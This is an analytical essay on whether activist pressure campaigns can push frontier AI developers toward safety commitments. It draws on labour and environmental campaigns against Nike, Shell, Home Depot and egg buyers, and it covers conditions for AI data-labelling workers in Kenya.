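# Can Pressure Campaigns Constrain Frontier AI Developers? Lessons from Labour and Environmental Standards

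## Pressure campaigns, private rules and the argument for using them on AI companies

A pressure campaign is an organised effort by people outside government to change a company's conduct by harming its business or threatening to. Since the 1990s, unions, student groups, consumers and investors have used such campaigns to push multinational companies into accepting labour and environmental rules that no government had imposed. Some people now want to use them on frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their case rests heavily on campaigns in older industries, the best known of which targeted the shoe company Nike.

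### The campaign against Nike

Nike designs and advertises shoes, and contractors make them. By 1998 about 530,000 people were working on its shoes and clothes on any given day, according to a speech by its founder and chief executive, Phil Knight, quoted in Wilsey and Lichtig's *The Nike Controversy*.

The campaign grew out of a wage survey. In 1989 Jeff Ballinger, a lawyer who had once organised textile workers, received $40,000 from the US Agency for International Development to find out whether Indonesian export factories paid the legal minimum wage. More than half of the companies paid less, and the plants that made Nike's shoes were among the worst, as Bullert (2000) recounts in *Strategic Public Relations, Sweatshops, and the Making of a Global Movement*, a history broadly sympathetic to the campaigners. Ballinger then published a worker's annotated pay slip in *Harper's Magazine*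 as *The new free-trade heel* (1992). The worker, Sadisah, earned about 14 cents an hour, and Ballinger put the labour cost of an $80 pair of shoes at roughly 12 cents.

Few people noticed. Bullert counts only 21 articles in the US press between 1989 and 1995 that linked Nike to strikes in Indonesia. In 1996 Global Exchange, a San Francisco human rights group with its own publicist, heard about Ballinger's work and paid for Cicih Sukaesih to tour five American cities. A Nike supplier had fired her for helping to organise a walk-out. A *New York Times* columnist wrote about her just before she arrived. She took reporters into shoe shops and tried on the running shoes that her former colleagues made. Coverage in major newspapers nearly tripled that year. The evidence had been available for most of a decade, but Global Exchange gave journalists a person they could photograph.

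Nike's managers changed their response as the coverage grew. At first they said the workers were employed by contractors and so were not Nike's problem, according to a teaching text from MIT OpenCourseWare. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that they also questioned the critics' motives before joining a White House task force on clothing factories and sending Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, to inspect suppliers. Young largely cleared the company in June 1997. That autumn, an audit of one Vietnamese plant leaked. Nike had commissioned it from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Mother Jones' *Leaked Audit* (1997) reported that the inspectors had found illegal levels of two solvents, workers without protective clothing, and overtime beyond Vietnam's legal limit.

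Knight thought it "pretty funny" that critics doubted the independence of an accounting firm because Nike paid it. He had a point on this audit, since the inspectors recorded the violations. But the public learned of them only because somebody leaked the report.

Protesters and camera crews turned up at the openings of Nike's flagship shops just when Knight was planning three more, according to Literary Hub's *The Student Movements That Went Toe-to-Toe With Nike*. Executives also saw the share price fall as bad coverage increased, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. Neither account separates the campaign's effect from other influences on Nike's sales and share price in those years, such as the Asian currency crisis of 1997, so it is safer to say that Nike's managers believed the campaign was hurting them than to estimate the damage.

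On 12 May 1998 Knight announced six initiatives, which Nike's *Corporate Responsibility*, a chapter of that year's annual report, sets out. Nike would:

- bring non-governmental organisations into its factory monitoring;
- raise the minimum age to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere;
- bring factory air up to American workplace standards and replace solvent-based glues;
- by 2002, buy shoes only from factories that offered some after-hours education;
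- expand a programme of small business loans to women;
- fund research and hold open forums on its own practices.

Knight offered nothing on wages or the length of the working day. He also continued to deny the abuse charges, as the reporter Danielle Knight (1998) noted the same day in *Nike's Initiative to Improve Factory Conditions*. In the speech, his line that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse" comes in a list of critics' claims about the company, though later writers often quote it as a confession.

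The campaign's best-measured gain was in wages, which Knight's promises left out, and it came before he made them. *Improving the Conditions of Workers?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2005) uses Indonesian factory data from 1990 to 1996 to compare foreign-owned and exporting textile, clothing and shoe plants in the districts that activists had targeted with similar plants elsewhere in the country. Real wages for production workers rose 20 to 25 percent more in the targeted districts. In the same years, the US government was threatening Indonesia's trade privileges and Indonesia was raising its minimum wage steeply. Both pressures applied to the whole country, so the comparison should remove most of their effect, though not all of it if Indonesian officials enforced the wage law hardest in the places that foreigners were watching.

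### Promises, contracts and private regimes

Knight's initiatives were voluntary commitments, which a company can weaken or drop without breaching an enforceable obligation. In 2005 workers from factories in five countries tried to hold Wal-Mart to such a commitment by suing it for failing to enforce its own code of conduct on its suppliers. They lost, and the court reasoned that liability would discourage American companies from making voluntary efforts at all (van Thiel 2025, *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law*). A binding agreement is a contract under which another party can obtain a remedy from an arbitrator or a court if the company breaks its promise. The usual example is the Bangladesh Accord, which clothing brands signed with unions after the Rana Plaza factory collapse.

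A private regime goes further than a promise by one company. It is a set of rules for companies, with some way of applying them, that parties other than the state create and run. The sweatshop campaigns produced two rival regimes. The Fair Labor Association grew out of the White House task force on which Nike sat. Its member companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, keep the working week to 60 hours and monitor their factories, but the monitoring results stayed confidential. The clothing workers' union and most of the labour and human rights groups walked out, partly because the monitoring was weak. In April 2000 student activists launched the Workers Rights Consortium instead, with students, university administrators and members of its advisory council on its board. Universities that joined had to demand a living wage and the right to organise from the firms that made their branded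 clothing, and those firms had to disclose conditions in their factories. Knight withdrew a $30 million commitment to the University of Oregon, his old university, because it had joined. He had been willing to sit on the task force, so he presumably objected to companies having no part in running the consortium.

Van Thiel, following the sociologist Tim Bartley, calls such schemes private because they are formally independent of government yet amount to more than industry self-regulation. Unlike both, state regulation binds a company whether or not the company agrees. In practice, governments are often involved in private regimes, as the White House was here.

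Pressure campaigns also differ from an industry's own lobbying for rules, though in AI the two now use much the same words. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown, and Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly backed him, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). Within days, Evan Greer, director of the campaign group Fight for the Future, accepted the warning about danger but rejected the idea that the industry could regulate itself, in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). When a chief executive asks for rules, nobody has made it damaging for his company to refuse them, and he can stop asking. Appeals from employees are harder to classify. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff and executives of AI companies called for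 an international framework able to slow development, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*. Staff can harm an employer's business, but a letter that executives also sign does not obviously threaten to do so.

### Who has proposed it for AI

The most direct proposal came in 2023 from people who knew the farm-animal movement, where charities had won cage-free egg pledges from most of the large food companies. They observed that AI safety had research institutes that advised governments and developers, and small protest groups that wanted development to stop, but hardly any organisations with permanent staff who kept up steady pressure on particular companies for particular changes. People in the same movement objected almost at once that a food company can work out the modest cost of cage-free eggs, while a developer that slows down in a race for a very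 valuable technology may not be able to put any limit on what it could lose.

Academic interest is slightly older. In *Governing AI through ethical standards* (2022), Auld, Casovan and colleagues drew on the history of other private governance schemes to ask how AI standards might develop. (Two of the four worked at the Responsible AI Institute, so they had a stake in the answer.) According to the Institute's summary of the article, companies and civil society groups may use private rules to fend off state regulation, to push the state into adopting particular rules, or to lead and inspire it. This is encouraging for campaigners, who may fight for a certification scheme as a first step towards law, but a company can end up using the scheme as its best argument that no law is necessary.

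Others propose private rules for AI that don't depend on a pressure campaign. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards drawn up in open meetings of many interested parties, which they call a "second-best" when ideal governance is out of reach. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Ball's scheme relies on the state to make joining attractive, whereas a pressure campaign has to make staying out painful. That is much harder for a small organisation to do, although it does not require a legislature.

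### What campaigners want from AI developers

One of the more modest demands is an outside audit, in which a developer lets independent testers examine its models and publishes what they find. Even this was hard to ask for in 2023, because would-be campaigners could not yet specify which audit they meant, who would carry it out or which models it would cover. These details matter because companies tend to agree readily to vague demands.

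Other groups want limits on one use of AI. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on technology companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack. A company could agree to this and keep building more capable models.

Then come demands about development itself. In October 2025 more than 800 public figures and AI experts called for a halt to work on AI that surpasses human intelligence, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They would lift the ban only with "broad scientific consensus" that such systems can be safe and controllable, and with "strong public buy-in", in the wording that The Decoder quotes in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. American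 unions have since joined in. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. (The labour institute through which Ballinger received his survey money in 1989 was an AFL-CIO affiliate too.)

The broadest demand dates from 29 September 2026. More than 60 organisations and experts, by the count in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, want development, deployment and sale of frontier AI to stop at once. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement. They ask governments to impose the moratorium and negotiate a treaty, companies to cease work, and investors to pause financing and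 use their influence over the firms they own. They would keep the moratorium until five conditions hold:

- independent bodies assess and certify advanced models before release;
- companies disclose safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests;
- companies have a legal duty to prevent harm across their supply chains, with criminal liability for executives;
- governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it;
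- strict controls apply in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Most of these conditions require legislation. Developers could stop work voluntarily, but they could not make their own executives criminally liable. A campaign for the whole package is therefore largely a campaign for legislation, and pressure on companies and investors is one way to achieve it.

### Four premises

The argument for using pressure campaigns to make frontier AI safer needs all of the following to be true:

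1. Outsiders can make refusal cost a developer more than agreement.
2. The resulting promise can be made to hold.
3. Outsiders can check whether the developer complies.
4. The promise covers enough of the industry to reduce the risk.

Nike's critics met the first premise, at least for the things Knight was willing to give, but did worse on the second. Nike said it would drop any factory that refused its new standards, and reported having dropped eight in the previous year for breaking its code. Its contractors therefore faced a real penalty, but Nike itself faced none that a worker or union could invoke. Checking depended on leaks and the campaigners' own investigations. In October 1999 Ballinger published a survey of 2,300 workers at five Indonesian factories, a third of whom said their employers forced them to work overtime. By the following spring the campaigners were arguing about whether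 to stop. Medea Benjamin of Global Exchange praised Nike for removing toxic glues, while others wanted to continue until it paid a living wage. That dispute also bears on the second premise, because when nobody can enforce a promise, a company is held to it mainly by the threat of a renewed campaign.

Coverage was also patchy. The wage gains Harrison and Scorse measured went to workers in foreign-owned and exporting plants, and Indonesian-owned clothing and shoe factories raised pay by less than other Indonesian-owned firms did. For labour standards this is disappointing but tolerable, since a worker in a covered factory is better off regardless of conditions in other factories. But for the gravest risks from AI, the public may be no safer if one developer stops building a dangerous kind of system and a rival builds it anyway.

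How much the argument depends on each premise varies with the demand. An audit of a single developer is worth having even if its competitors refuse one, and it places a relatively small burden on the developer, so the case for an audit campaign depends less on the first and fourth premises and heavily on the third. A moratorium by one company alone would harm that company enormously and might achieve very little.

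## What makes a company give in to a campaign

Leverage is the ability to make refusal cost a company more than agreement would. For a company that cares only about profit, it comes down to an inequality. The company concedes when

p × H + F > D

Here p is the company's own estimate of the chance that the campaign catches on, and H is the profit it would lose if that happened. F is what it would spend on publicists, lawyers and managers' time to fight the campaign. D is the cost of doing what the campaigners ask.

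Suppose a retailer sells $4 billion of goods a year and keeps 40 cents of each dollar as gross profit. Campaigners want it to drop a supplier that sells it $30 million of towels a year. Another supplier charges 8 percent more, which comes to $7.2 million over three years, and new contracts and inspections add $0.8 million. If the campaign catches on, the retailer expects to lose 2 percent of a year's sales.

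Now suppose a software company earns $10 billion a year in gross profit, and campaigners ask it to hold back its main new product for six months. The product should earn $500 million a month. Of the $3 billion that the company postpones, it would lose $1.2 billion for good, and a rival would meanwhile sign up customers worth another $2 billion. A campaign that caught on would cost it 5 percent of a year's gross profit. (The figures in both examples are invented.)

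| | Retailer changing a supplier | Software company delaying its product |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the campaign catches on (p) | 20% | 20% |
| Harm if it does (H) | $32 million | $500 million |
| Cost of fighting (F) | $3 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost of refusing (p × H + F) | $9.4 million | $120 million |
| Cost of the demand (D) | $8 million | $3.2 billion |

The retailer gives in by a narrow margin. If it put the chance of the campaign catching on at 10 percent, refusing would cost an expected $6.2 million and it would refuse. The campaigners therefore have to push its estimate past about 16 percent, which a few well-attended protests might do. Raising the software company's estimate would not change its decision, because even a campaign that was certain to catch on would cost it $520 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the delay.

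H covers only the losses that conceding would prevent. *Strategic Activism And Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2006) presents a formal theory in which a campaign consists of a demand, a threat and a promised reward if the company complies. The reward is usually that the campaigners stop. If the company expects them to return next month with a larger demand, it gains very little by conceding. Executives also worry that giving in once will mark the company as an easy target, which adds to D, while a concession that pleases customers reduces D.

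### Choosing an issue and a target

David Baron, an economist at Stanford's business school, calls contests of this kind "private politics". *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) defines the term as strategic competition in which activists try to make a company change its practices without relying on lawmakers or law enforcement. In Baron's *Private Politics*, the term also covers bargaining over a settlement and maintaining the resulting agreement.

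One of his examples is Greenpeace's campaign against Coca-Cola in 2000, when the company was sponsoring the Sydney Olympics. Coca-Cola cooled its vending machines with hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases. Greenpeace published a poster of the company's cartoon polar bears sitting on melting ice and asked people to paste it on the machines, rather than lobbying the Australian government to ban the gases. Coca-Cola promised to stop using the gases in refrigeration by the 2004 Games.

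Baron advises activists to pick an issue that is easy to explain, that most people will find morally compelling and that reporters will want to cover. The best targets sell to consumers who can easily switch brands. Companies that sell to other businesses, such as makers of machine tools, are less vulnerable.

Shell was close to an ideal target in 1995, when Shell UK planned to sink the Brent Spar, a 14,500-ton oil storage platform, in deep water. Greenpeace activists occupied the platform with nine journalists, and German television showed the soaked occupiers for three weeks. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 20 to 30 percent, and by up to 40 percent in some areas. In June, Shell UK gave up the plan and said it would try to dismantle the platform on land.

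Shell may well have been right that deep-sea disposal was better for the environment. When the chairman of Shell Germany told Greenpeace that studies favoured it, a campaigner replied that "Joe Six-Pack won't understand your technical details". Greenpeace later apologised for overestimating the oil left on board. The boycott hurt Shell regardless, so a campaign's leverage is poor evidence that its demand is a good one. This should worry anyone hoping to campaign on a subject as technical as AI safety, because a demand simple enough to fit on a poster may not be the one that reduces the risk.

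Jesse Jackson backed down in his campaign against the brewer Anheuser-Busch. He reasoned that black Americans drank 15 percent of the company's beer, so in 1982 he asked that black-owned businesses make up 15 percent of its wholesalers and receive 15 percent of its purchases and bank deposits. He threatened a boycott under the slogan "Bud is a dud". The issue was simple and beer drinkers could easily switch brands, but the company could point to the $10 million it already kept in minority-owned banks and the $18 million of goods it bought from minority suppliers. A black vice president who sat on its board followed Jackson from city to city, giving his own press conferences. In September 1983 Jackson met the chairman and attributed his earlier criticism to "a failure of communication".

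A good reputation can expose a company to pressure. BP presented itself as the green oil company in the late 1990s, and Greenpeace praised it for that. When BP sought to drill in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, a Greenpeace campaigner said BP's branding had prompted the group to hold it to its "implicit promises". In 2002 BP left the lobbying group that wanted the refuge opened. AI developers that advertise their concern for safety are presumably exposed in the same way.

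### Waiting each other out

Real campaigns are long and costly for both sides. Egorov and Harstad (2018) model this with three players in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*. The firm can adopt a permanent rule for itself at any time, the activist can start a costly boycott and later end it, and the government can step in and regulate.

A boycott that has caught on costs the retailer about $2.7 million a month, and conceding costs $8 million. Holding out for another month makes sense only if the retailer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the campaigners will give up during that month. The campaigners make a similar calculation about their own money and volunteers. Both calculations change if regulation is likely. A firm that expects a law to require the same thing anyway loses little by going first, and activists who expect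 the law have less reason to pay for a boycott.

Egorov and Harstad find that whether a firm gives in depends heavily on competition. In a competitive industry, activists can recruit shoppers easily because close substitutes are on sale, while the firm has thin margins and may never win its customers back. Such a firm will probably give in early, perhaps before any boycott begins. In a concentrated industry, activists rarely start boycotts because they are hard to run and firms can easily withstand them, so the regulator usually decides the issue.

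Their two main examples are Shell, which sold much the same petrol as its rivals, and Nestlé, which had a dominant position in food and drink. Nestlé withstood a boycott over its marketing of infant formula for more than a decade, until regulators in many countries intervened. Both cases fit the theory, but the campaigns also made different demands. Shell had to dispose of one platform differently, while Nestlé had to change how it sold a product around the world. That difference alone would lead us to expect more resistance from Nestlé.

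Frontier AI is hard to classify this way because only a few companies build the leading models, as in a concentrated industry, but subscribers can switch chatbots in minutes.

### Share prices, concessions and wages

At a seminar in February 2021, two American sociologists gave opposite answers under the same title, *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* Soule (2021) answered yes, and Brayden King (2021), in slides, answered no. Both cited their joint 2007 paper, which measured how protests affect share prices.

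For that paper, the two sociologists studied 342 protests against listed American companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They used the preceding 239 days to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then added up the gaps between actual and expected returns from 20 days before the protest to five days after. On average, the shares ended about 1 percent below expectation. But companies also announce earnings, mergers and lawsuits, and when they excluded protests that coincided with such news, the average shortfall shrank to 0.4 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $40 million, which shareholders may soon regain.

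Protests about labour lowered share returns by about 4 percentage points more than other protests did, and protests about consumer issues by about 5.5 points more. Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a detectable difference. Companies that the newspaper had already covered heavily lost less, and the paper's explanation is that investors learned little from those protests. The same may be true of AI developers, which are in the news every day. The paper did not test whether a fall in the share price made executives concede.

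King's later work looks at concessions in 133 boycotts, targeting 177 companies, that five national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005. According to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. The target's shares fell by half a percent on average after the announcement and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. Boycotts of highly admired companies drew 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies outside *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking. King concluded that admired companies do better to concede early.

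King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, also found that companies were more likely to concede to a boycott when it received heavy newspaper coverage, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. Nike fit this pattern in 1998.

Lost sales seem to play a smaller part. King told Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* in 2017 that the typical boycott hardly affects revenue, because people keep buying out of habit or were never customers (his example was animal rights activists boycotting KFC). Soule's slides give larger effects, including a 4.7 percent fall in sales after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s and a $50 million loss at Fruit of the Loom during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. Both can be right, because King was describing the typical boycott and Soule's examples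 are among the best-organised campaigns on record. By 2017 King also suspected that boycotts had become so frequent that a company might do best to wait for media attention to fade.

Companies can also respond to a campaign by publicising their good works, an option the inequality leaves out. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts and found that targets did more of this in response. This dilutes the criticism without acknowledging the campaign, and it costs much less than conceding. A campaign with a vague demand will struggle to explain why it isn't enough.

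The extra wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting plants in Indonesia's targeted districts is better evidence of what a campaign can win, because it is money that workers received. Skilled workers at the same plants got no extra rise, Harrison and Scorse report, and a local boom would probably have lifted their pay too. Unskilled workers at targeted plants also gained from the higher minimum wage. Together the two pressures raised their real wages by half, according to Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*

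The campaigns did not reduce overall employment, although critics had warned that higher wages would lead to job losses. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving plants hired enough people to make up for it. *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), the later version of the study, reports lower profits and investment at the targeted firms and an added risk of closure for the smaller plants.

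Those profits mostly belonged to contractors. Nike was the lead firm, meaning that its orders gave it power over the factories, but the contractors bore much of the cost of better pay. This makes D small for the company that decides whether to give in. A developer that delays its own model has no contractor to absorb the loss.

### Timber and eggs

Two campaigns show how much campaigners can win with a narrow demand that outsiders can check. In 1997 the Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, began pressing Home Depot, the largest home-improvement chain in the United States, to stop selling wood from old-growth forests. Activists protested at its shops across the country and hung a banner at its headquarters in Atlanta. In August 1999 Home Depot announced that it would stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and give preference to wood certified by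 a third party as meeting a published standard for forest management. Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, adopted a similar policy the following year.

Home Depot could agree to this pledge because wood was one of many things it sold, and it could tell suppliers to find other sources. By its own figures, its purchases of certified wood grew about tenfold over the next few years, although certified wood remained a small share of the total. The half of the pledge about endangered forests was harder to check, because people first had to agree on which forests were endangered.

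The cage-free egg campaigns were more uniform and covered far more companies. Animal charities asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date. Some charities worked with companies on friendly terms, while others began with a polite request and moved on to petitions, protests and bad publicity if the company refused. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly every big retailer, fast-food company and caterer in America and Europe promised to stop buying these eggs.

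By 2023 almost 1,000 companies had gone cage-free, or 88 percent of those that had promised to do so by the end of 2022. The count comes from Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded many of the campaigns. That is a high rate for promises that nobody could enforce in court. But a small restaurant chain counts the same as a supermarket giant, and the figure excludes many of the biggest American grocers, which had set their deadlines for 2025. Even so, compliance can be measured, since anyone can ask a company what percentage of its eggs is cage-free.

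Animal charities also made a firm demand before they knew exactly what to ask for. They wanted chicken producers to use slower-growing breeds, but researchers had not yet worked out which were best. The charities therefore asked companies to commit to whichever breeds a named certifier approved once the University of Guelph finished its research. An AI developer could similarly agree to publish its results on whatever tests an independent body later approves. That would require a body that both sides trusted, and in 2023 would-be AI campaigners complained that none existed.

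### The campaigns nobody counts

Baron warns that "the boycotts we remember are generally the ones that worked," and he suspects that full records would show that most fail. King's one-in-four success rate is also too high as a guide to boycotts in general, because it covers only those that reached a national newspaper, and press coverage is one of the things that make companies concede.

Campaigners also choose their targets. King and his co-author found in their 2007 paper that protesters favoured large companies that were performing poorly and had faced protests before. When they corrected for this statistically, the effect on share prices barely changed. Nobody has made an equivalent correction for the egg pledges or for Home Depot. The charities targeted companies for which eggs were a minor expense, and the Rainforest Action Network chose Home Depot, a well-known retailer with many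 other products to sell.

Theory predicts such sorting. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) models a confrontational group and a cooperative one choosing between companies. When campaigns occur in the model, the confrontational group targets a company that cares only about profit, while the cooperative group works with a socially responsible one. The cooperative group benefits from the other's threats and has reason to help pay for them. A cooperative agreement may therefore result partly from a campaign against a different company, and comparing the two groups' success rates would miss this effect.

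Other omissions make campaigns look weaker than they are. Many companies change their policies before anyone targets them, or agree to a minor demand as soon as they receive it, and lists of boycotts omit these successes. Baron compares this to the presidential veto, whose influence can't be measured by counting vetoes because Congress rewrites bills to avoid them.

A campaign's overall success rate can differ widely from the success rate of its boycotts. Suppose campaigners write to 100 companies. Forty agree at once, and the campaigners leave another 40 alone because they think them hopeless. They boycott the remaining 20, and five give in. A researcher who studies only the boycotts would find a success rate of 25 percent, although 45 of the 100 companies agreed to the campaign's demands. Neither figure shows how the 40 companies thought hopeless would have responded to pressure. A frontier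 developer asked to slow down seems much more similar to those companies than to a restaurant chain asked to change the eggs it buys.

### When giving in costs more than any campaign

In 2023, a former campaigner at The Humane League, one of the charities behind the egg pledges, who had left to explore similar work on AI, raised the objection that a developer, unlike a food company, may face an unlimited loss if it concedes. The campaigner had come to believe, from experience rather than statistical evidence, that a sum much like the inequality above explains most of the difference between companies that give in and companies that don't. Switching to cage-free eggs takes a few months and adds perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the price of one ingredient. Google, by contrast, held more than 90 percent of the search market and still went into "code red" when rivals launched chatbots. If developers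 are right about how much the technology is worth, a campaign would have to threaten an enormous loss to win any safeguard that slowed them down.

The objection is strong against demands for delay but weaker against other demands. Suppose campaigners ask the software company from the earlier example for an outside audit that costs $30 million. Refusing has an expected cost of $120 million, so the company agrees. If the audit also delays the release by two weeks, and the losses from delay build up evenly, agreeing costs almost $250 million more and the company refuses. Campaigners for audits should therefore care a great deal about whether the testing can be done without delaying the release.

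Another participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that the race between developers also gives campaigners an opening, because if falling behind is so expensive, even a small disruption is expensive. Each month of delay costs the software company about $530 million, more than it would lose in a year from a successful boycott. This argument made the former Humane League campaigner much less certain of the objection. But campaigners would need a way to cause the delay. In Greensboro in 1960, civil rights protesters disrupted business at Woolworth's by sitting at its segregated lunch counter, which drove regular customers away. A Woolworth's manager put the store's losses at about $200,000, and the counter eventually served everyone. Customers cannot delay a new model by cancelling their subscriptions, but engineers might be able to by refusing to work on it.

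An agreement that covered every serious rival would reduce the cost of delay. In the example, $2 billion of the $3.2 billion cost comes from customers who sign up with a rival during the delay. The company would avoid that loss if its rivals all waited too. The remaining $1.2 billion would still be ten times the expected cost of refusing, so the campaign would also have to be much stronger to make the company give in.

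The Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island comes close to the most convincing kind of case, in which campaigners make a company give up something central to its business. Most local people supported the plant when the Long Island Lighting Company first planned it. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, protesters shifted the debate from the price of electricity to whether residents could escape in an emergency. They won over Suffolk County and the governor of New York, who refused to take part in the evacuation plan that the plant needed for its licence. The company finished the plant at a cost of more than $5 billion, but in 1989 agreed to close it without ever having run it commercially. A boycott could not have cost the company that much, although its customers ended up paying most of the bill through their electricity rates.

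## How the AI supply chain differs from clothing and timber

A chokepoint is a supplier, site or service that a company depends on and cannot quickly replace. Shoreham's owner faced one because it needed the cooperation of local officials and could not get it elsewhere. Nike's critics did not need a chokepoint, because Nike had enough power over its contractors that a single concession could change conditions in many factories at once. In frontier AI, by contrast, suppliers hold much of the power.

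### Where the harm happens

Cotton passes through a mill and a sewing factory before a brand puts its label on the shirt. Wood goes from a forest to a sawmill, then to a wholesaler and a shop. In both chains, the well-known company is near the end and buys from suppliers it can replace, and the harm happens at those suppliers. Glue fumes, for example, hurt the people who make shoes, not those who wear them, so Nike could change the glue and keep selling much the same shoe.

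A frontier developer rents computer chips, trains a model on them and sells access to it. People fear the model itself, because someone might use it to build a weapon or because its makers might lose control of it. To meet a demand about those dangers, the developer has to change the model or how it builds the model, because switching to a supplier with better practices would not address them.

In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) point out that most AI audits cover harm from using a system and ignore exploitative labour and pollution further up the supply chain. They propose addressing these with audits and certification borrowed from other industries. The proposal is sensible, but it applies these methods only to the kinds of harm they already address elsewhere. A developer could pay every data labeller well, run on clean electricity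 and still sell a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

Victims also matter to a campaign. Nike's critics had Cicih Sukaesih, and her former colleagues were in the factory every day to notice if conditions got worse. Timber campaigners can use a photograph of a cleared hillside to nearly the same effect. The worst outcomes people fear from AI have not happened to anyone yet, so campaigners have to ask the public to act on a forecast.

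### Data work

One part of the AI supply chain looks much like Nike's. Models learn partly from examples that people have labelled, and social media companies need moderators to decide which reported posts to remove. Technology companies hand much of this work to contractors in low-wage countries. The client is famous, the workers can be identified, and anyone can compare their pay with the cost of living.

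Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on pay and conditions, has assessed one such contractor, Sama, twice. Sama employs more than 3,000 people in Kenya, and its clients have included Meta and Microsoft. It invited Fairwork to assess it in 2023 and scored 0 out of 10. After it supplied more evidence and made or promised 24 changes, it scored 5.

For the follow-up, Sama refused access to its sites and would not allow a company-wide survey. The researchers instead found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. They could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 promises, and its score fell to 3. Sama earned points for paying the minimum wage, safe working conditions and decent contracts, but none for management or for letting workers organise.

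The fall in Sama's score does not mean that conditions got worse, and Fairwork found that some had improved. In 2023 a company could earn a point for a promise, but in 2025 the researchers wanted evidence that it was being kept, so the 2023 score of 5 was probably too generous. For example, Sama had promised a living wage, but its calculation left out food for workers' dependents. Its lowest monthly salary in Kenya rose by about 2 percent, to $238, during the second assessment.

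Kenyan workers have also organised. The Data Labelers Association signed up 339 members in its first week (Computer Weekly, *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*) and had 1,100 by June 2026 (WageIndicator, *Life After Meta*, 2026). The gains so far are small. CloudFactory, another contractor, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. A Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). But Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government wants outsourcing jobs and has in effect taken Meta's side.

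The methods of the sweatshop campaigns carry over to AI, and so does one of their worst failures. Garment unions call it "cut and run": bad publicity about a supplier leads the brand to leave, and the workers who spoke up suffer for it. In February 2026, Sama workers told Swedish newspapers that they had to watch private footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people having sex. Meta ended its contract with Sama within two months, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). The timing does not prove that the disclosures were the reason.

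Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that 30 former moderators are suing both Sama and its client, Meta, for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million).

A campaign for data workers has a good chance of winning something, because its demands are cheap. Mark Graham, who founded the Oxford project, says in Verdict's *Workers powering the AI industry face terrible conditions* that dozens of worthwhile reforms cost nothing. Even large pay rises would be affordable. Doubling the pay of 10,000 labellers on Sama's lowest Kenyan salary would cost a developer about $29 million a year. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the raise would add 0.15 percent to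 the annual bill.

For the same reason, it would not slow model development or make the models safer. Better-paid labellers would train the same model. They could strike, as workers at Covalen, a Dublin contractor that does AI training for Meta, did in January 2026, according to the Dutch research group SOMO. But a strike cannot block development if the client can drop the contractor within two months. Data workers also might not support a slowdown. After Meta left, the association's president, Joan Kinyua, hoped that new companies would come to Kenya and hire.

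### Suppliers stronger than their customers

An AI developer cannot easily replace the suppliers of its computing power. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures those chips, as well as chips for Google and Amazon. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells.

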